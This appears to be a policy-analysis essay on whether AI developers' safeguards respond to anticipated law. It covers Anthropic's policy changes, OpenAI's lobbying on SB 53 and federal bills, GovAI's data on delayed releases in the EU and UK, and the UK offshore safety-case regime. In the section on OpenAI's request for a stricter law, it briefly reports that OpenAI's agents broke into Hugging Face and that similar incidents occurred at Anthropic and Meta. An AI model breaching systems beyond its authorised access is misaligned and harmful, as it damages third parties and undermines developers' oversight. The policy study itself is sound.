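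Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

- The evidence about thresholds was ambiguous. Quick biology tests could no longer settle how dangerous its models were. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported didn't settle it either, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models arrive before they finish.
- There was "an anti-regulatory political climate".
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible", and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

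Anthropic also wrote that if one developer paused while others raced ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

These reasons fit the idea that commitments weaken when a company stops expecting a law. The White House opposed state AI laws, and a strict federal law seemed unlikely. But the mechanism differs from the one in Maxwell and colleagues' model. Anthropic wanted a law that also bound its competitors, so that it would not be in danger of pausing alone. As such a law became less likely, keeping the promise became riskier.

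The dates of other changes fit less well with the idea that Anthropic's commitments simply followed the prospect of law. Anthropic loosened its policy in March and May 2025, while state bills were advancing. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after that, most visibly among Trump administration officials. If Anthropic's commitments simply followed the prospect of law, it should have begun to tighten them then, but in May it raised its threshold for novel biological weapons. However, a few months of politics friendlier to regulation may not be enough to change a policy, and a bill under discussion doesn't bind a company's competitors.

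SB 53 could itself have encouraged Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, because such a promise is riskier when a court might enforce it. Anthropic dropped it eight weeks after the law took effect and two weeks after Nolan reported the allegation that OpenAI had broken the law. However, Anthropic didn't give legal risk as a reason, and its separate document for its SB 53 duties reduced the legal risk from the voluntary policy.

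The political climate probably contributed, since Anthropic had little to gain by inventing that reason. It was one of several causes, and the ambiguous tests and unachievable security requirements would have caused problems under any government. Anthropic considered keeping the commitment on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would go against the policy's purpose.

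### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

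OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, which was the kind of incident OpenAI wanted the law to cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that neither that break-in nor similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta had triggered SB 53.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes a less flattering explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argued that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI had said its new security measures came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". In its 2025 letter, OpenAI had warned that large firms can absorb such costs but young companies often can't.

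One weakness of this explanation is that SB 53's heaviest duties already exempt small companies, so the amendment would burden them only if California also lowered the law's revenue limit. The competitors it would affect immediately are OpenAI's largest, which can afford to comply. Kimura himself thought the rules could both favour OpenAI and be necessary.

OpenAI extended its monitoring of GPT-6 Astra two weeks before the request. If California adopts the amendment, a before-and-after comparison at OpenAI will show little change. That will be a roughly correct measure of the law's effect there, because the break-ins and the company's own framework had already led it to act. Any effect would have to appear at other developers, or later at OpenAI if the law stops it from cutting the monitoring to save computing power.

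OpenAI went further in September, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open*, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more Californian bills, some of which OpenAI had not endorsed before. He attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. One of the four, AB 1864, would require DNA synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. It deals directly with biological weapons but puts the cost on other companies, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that it would accept costs itself. Two others concern the organisations that would assess or audit AI developers, so in those cases OpenAI was supporting scrutiny of itself.

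OpenAI's Lehane (2026) argued in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that states should pass similar laws, with published frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, until these amounted to a national standard. He warned states to leave highly technical reviews and national security decisions to federal experts. OpenAI may therefore have supported moderate state laws partly to avoid stricter or conflicting ones. That would be an attempt to shape the law, but OpenAI could also have sincerely changed its mind after the break-ins.

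### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, developers had more reason to expect a federal law than at any earlier time in Trump's second term. Three proposals were pending. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
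- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, took its text from that draft and focused on audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

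An 18-month delay before a law applies would give developers plenty of time to act early. A study of the law would therefore need a baseline from before companies took it seriously, perhaps before April 2026. But models were weaker then, so the researcher would also have to estimate which safeguards newer models would have received if no law had been expected.

The industry is again helping to write the rules that may bind it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the largest AI companies' requests for regulation. If one of the bills passes in a form that matches the companies' current practice, their early adoption will again be poor evidence that they were responding to it.

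### Dated evidence of anticipation

The best evidence that a developer acted because of a coming law would be its internal compliance plans, especially if they were updated as the bill changed. SB 53 offers a natural test, because the duty to hire outside evaluators was in the bill for only part of the summer of 2025. A developer that began negotiating with evaluators in August and stopped once legislators had removed the duty was almost certainly responding to the bill, while one that continued had some other reason.

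Failed bills can also help show whether a company adopted a safeguard because it expected a law. Anthropic published its plans for real-time biology classifiers in October 2024, a few weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If fear of that bill had been the main reason for the classifiers, the company could have shelved them. But it may still have expected other laws, so this is only modest evidence that it wasn't acting in anticipation of one.

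Lobbying records can show whether a company was preparing for a law or trying to prevent it. California requires organisations that lobby to report which bills they worked on, and letters to officials show what the company wanted. These documents can also be used to correct later accounts. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That may be true of the period since it became law, but his letter of August 2025 shows the company looking for an easier way to comply.

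Job advertisements can show when a developer was preparing for a law, because they have dates and often describe the work. If a developer advertised before January 2026 for someone to manage SB 53 reporting, it was preparing for that law. An advertisement for an engineer to build biology classifiers is much less informative, because a company might want classifiers for many reasons. Counts of news coverage, like Malani and Reif's, could help establish when developers began to expect each law.

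It will be harder to tell why developers sign contracts with auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. A developer that signs a contract that month could be responding to the task force, preparing for Illinois's law, or hoping to influence the bills in Congress. If it first emailed the auditor before the task force set its deadline, the deadline can at most explain when it signed.

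## What can a large set of delayed releases add to single cases?

When a company offers the same model in several countries, researchers can compare its release decisions under different laws, which single cases usually don't allow. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and gives the researchers' judgment of the most likely reason, based on public sources.

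The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI counts 68 such events and tentatively names regulation as the main, though not necessarily the only, cause of 56 (82%). Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The published summary gives no cause for the remaining three, so regulation's share could be higher.

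That figure looks different when compared with all releases, including those that arrived on time. Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, so the 68 events seem to count the EU and the UK separately. If so, there were 750 possible delays, two for each model, and regulation was the main cause of an actual delay in about 7.5% of those cases. Calculating this share requires data on the on-time releases too.

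### Which laws caused the delays?

Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training models with personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how companies may use such data, and the UK has broadly similar rules. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced greater barriers than text models. GovAI suggests that delays were more common in the EU because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

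GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release. But the act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could still create barriers.

In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. This is limited evidence that the AI Act doesn't cause companies to delay or withhold models. If they released 40 models in those months and the act gave each a 7% chance of a delay, there would still be no delays about 5% of the time. Companies can also neglect an unenforced duty instead of delaying a release to meet it. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed,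 20 still missing* found that many developers had not published the summaries of training data that the act requires.

Commentators have sometimes blamed the AI Act anyway. In November 2024, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) discussed several delayed products and the laws cited for the delays: the Digital Markets Act for Apple, the GDPR for Meta and the AI Act for OpenAI. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another nine months, so they could have affected OpenAI only if it acted in anticipation of them.

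### Claude 3 Opus in the EU

In the spring of 2024, Claude 3 Opus was the most capable model available, according to the index GovAI used. People in the EU got access to it in Anthropic's web app 71 days after Americans did. Developers in the EU could use it from the first day through the API, the interface for building applications on a model. People in the UK did not have to wait for either.

These differences rule out several explanations. If Anthropic had feared what Europeans might do with the model, it would have closed the API as well. A law against the model itself would also have affected both routes. A general shortage of computing power doesn't explain why Anthropic served British app users and European developers but not European app users. The cause must therefore have been something about offering a consumer app in the EU. Anthropic had not yet offered the app there with any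 model, so the delay was not specific to Claude 3 Opus.

Data protection is a plausible explanation, because a consumer app collects conversations directly from the public, while a business that builds on the API takes on some responsibility for its own users' data. But British law was similar and the app was available in Britain, so the text of the law can't be the whole explanation. Stricter enforcement in the EU could explain the difference, as could translation, customer support or a decision to start with English-speaking markets. A dated exchange between Anthropic and a European data regulator would help to distinguish between these explanations, especially if the app opened soon after the regulator's questions ended.

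Meta openly stated its reason for withholding a different model. In 2024 it said it would not release a multimodal version of Llama, which could handle video and audio as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". SpaceWar reported that Meta named the GDPR as the problem. According to García, Meta still planned to launch the same models in the UK. This contrast fits Meta's complaint about unpredictability better than an objection to the law's wording.

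However, Meta also had an interest in lighter regulation, and blaming the GDPR put pressure on European lawmakers. Its explanation would be more credible if the delay lost it money. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after a release to earn good margins, so every week of delay hurts them. That is a reason to doubt that a company selling access would delay a model to make a political point, but it is a weaker reason for Llama, because Meta gave away the weights.

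### How good is the comparison?

Comparing a model's release dates in two places holds the model and the company constant. Staff are equally afraid of a model wherever its users live, so their fear can't explain why the company releases it in California before France. That fear was the hardest rival explanation to exclude in the cases of biology safeguards.

But the EU and the United States differ in more than their laws. If missing language support were the main cause of delays, the UK's delay rate should have been close to zero, because it is an English-speaking country, but the rate was 7%.

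GovAI's main finding would also hold even if a fair number of individual causes were wrong. Regulation's share would fall to half only if at least 22 of the 56 delays attributed to it had other causes. Scattered errors are unlikely to reach that number, but a single company's misleading explanation could affect many events. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. If it made a third of all the releases, it would account for about 32 of the roughly 41 events in the EU, and the other three companies together would have delayed or withheld less than 4% of their releases there.

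The comparison is weaker still for studying safeguards against catastrophic harm, because developers usually apply those everywhere. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model worldwide in 2025, so it would not count as a European delay relative to the United States. Anthropic's biology classifiers on Claude Opus 4 weren't limited to one region either. Even the withdrawals of June 2026 were worldwide, although the US order covered only foreign nationals. If the EU's rules led a developer to strengthen a model's safeguards for all its customers, the two release dates would match and the rules would appear to have had no effect.

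Counting delays also doesn't show whether they were worthwhile. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, said that policymakers should weigh delayed access when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). Civil society groups responded to earlier complaints about European delays by saying that safety comes first, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*. Choosing between these positions would also require measuring how much privacy Europeans gained.

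### Decisions that nobody sees

Even a list of 375 releases contains only models that a company released somewhere. Outsiders can see the safeguards a developer announces, but they seldom learn about a project it abandoned, a launch it quietly postponed, or a model it decided not to train. This matters if the hidden decisions have different causes from the visible ones.

Suppose developers changed their plans 100 times in a year, and a rule was responsible for 30 of those changes:

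| What the developer did | Number | Because of the rule | Visible to outsiders? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announced a safeguard at launch | 40 | 24 | Yes |
| Quietly postponed a release | 30 | 4 | No |
| Abandoned a project | 20 | 2 | No |
| Decided not to build a model | 10 | 0 | No |
| All changes | 100 | 30 | 40 visible |

A researcher who studied the 40 visible changes would credit the rule with 24 of them, or 60%, but the true share among all changes is 30%. The gap arises because, in this invented example, changes made because of a rule are more likely to become public. That is plausible when the rule itself requires publication, as California's SB 53 does. A manager who cancels a model because it costs too much doesn't have to explain why.

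The visible cases could also understate the rule's true share, which would be 84% if the rule had caused all 60 hidden changes. A developer might, for example, never start a project because it expects the safeguards to be too expensive. Internal planning documents would be the best evidence of such decisions, particularly lists of proposed models and the reasons for dropping them.

### Asking companies what they would have done anyway

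Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asked companies about the effect of its rules for offshore oil and gas. After a fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in July 1988, a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen recommended a new approach in November 1990. Regulations made in 1992 required operators to write a safety case for each installation, showing that they managed its dangers properly and had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 30, 1995, it was illegal to operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

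For HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), Aberdeen University researchers interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies, 21 of which had duties under the regulations. HSE let the researchers choose the companies and received anonymised results, so that managers would speak frankly. In most of the 21 companies, the researchers aimed to interview four people, from a board member to an installation manager, which let them compare colleagues' answers.

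To learn what companies would have done anyway, they asked what had influenced each company's system for managing safety and how much the company had spent on compliance beyond its normal operations.

Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their systems. Of the other 12, ten named the Cullen Report as the main influence. One respondent called the regulations' arrival a "happy coincidence". The regulations put some of Cullen's main recommendations into law, so companies that followed the report may have been preparing for them. The regulations therefore influenced 43% of the companies if only the direct answers count, and 90% if following Cullen also counts as preparation.

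The researchers estimated that the industry spent an extra £2.3–2.6 billion on safety between 1988 and the end of 1995 because of the disaster, the inquiry and the related rules. They attributed about half of this, £1.2–1.4 billion, to the safety case regulations. Much of the spending came early. The 19 companies with usable figures spent £878 million between 1988 and 1992, more than half of it on emergency shutdown valves, which a separate 1989 regulation required. Someone who knew only the dates might have mistaken the spending on valves for voluntary action or preparation for the later rules.

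HSE acknowledged most of the weaknesses in these answers. Companies found it hard to separate spending on the regulations from spending on their own response to the disaster and on ordinary business. Many had left out senior managers' time. Three smaller companies were too busy to take part, so the survey probably missed some of the firms that found the rules hardest to follow. Managers at the same company sometimes disagreed about what had changed and why. Some people in the industry felt that the regulations were getting credit for improvements companies had made themselves, which would give them a reason to play down the rules' effect.

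HSE's caveats were easily lost in later accounts of its evaluation. HSE also examined 13 installations and found that planned repairs and changes could cut the expected number of deaths by about 70%, from four a year to 1.19, but it warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. By 1996, Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* said the evaluation had estimated a 70% cut in risk "through the safety case regime".

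HSE's records of its reviews may be better evidence than the interviews, because a dated objection followed by a specific change is much easier to trace than a manager's memory of what influenced the company. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by the November 1995 deadline, but it accepted many of them only after the operator had committed to major improvements, which a count of refusals would miss. By March 1995, its staff had sent operators 13 written objections that had to be resolved before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. Operators answered some of these by installing new equipment or better protecting escape routes from fire.

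A later attempt to compare the offshore rules with a specific alternative was less successful. For HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, researchers asked what would have happened if an older certification system had continued after 1996. They had too little cost data and could not separate the new requirement's effect from other influences, so they relied on interviews instead. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, writing about safety cases in general, found very little research on whether the method works.

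A similar survey of frontier AI developers would also struggle to keep companies anonymous. HSE could hide one company among 21, but anyone in the industry would recognise an account of Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards. Researchers could avoid errors of memory by surveying developers before a rule takes effect. Before New York's RAISE Act takes effect, for instance, they could ask each developer which safeguards it has already funded, which it would cancel if a court struck the act down, and who would make that decision. A company could slant its answers to influence lawmakers, but researchers could later compare them with what it did.
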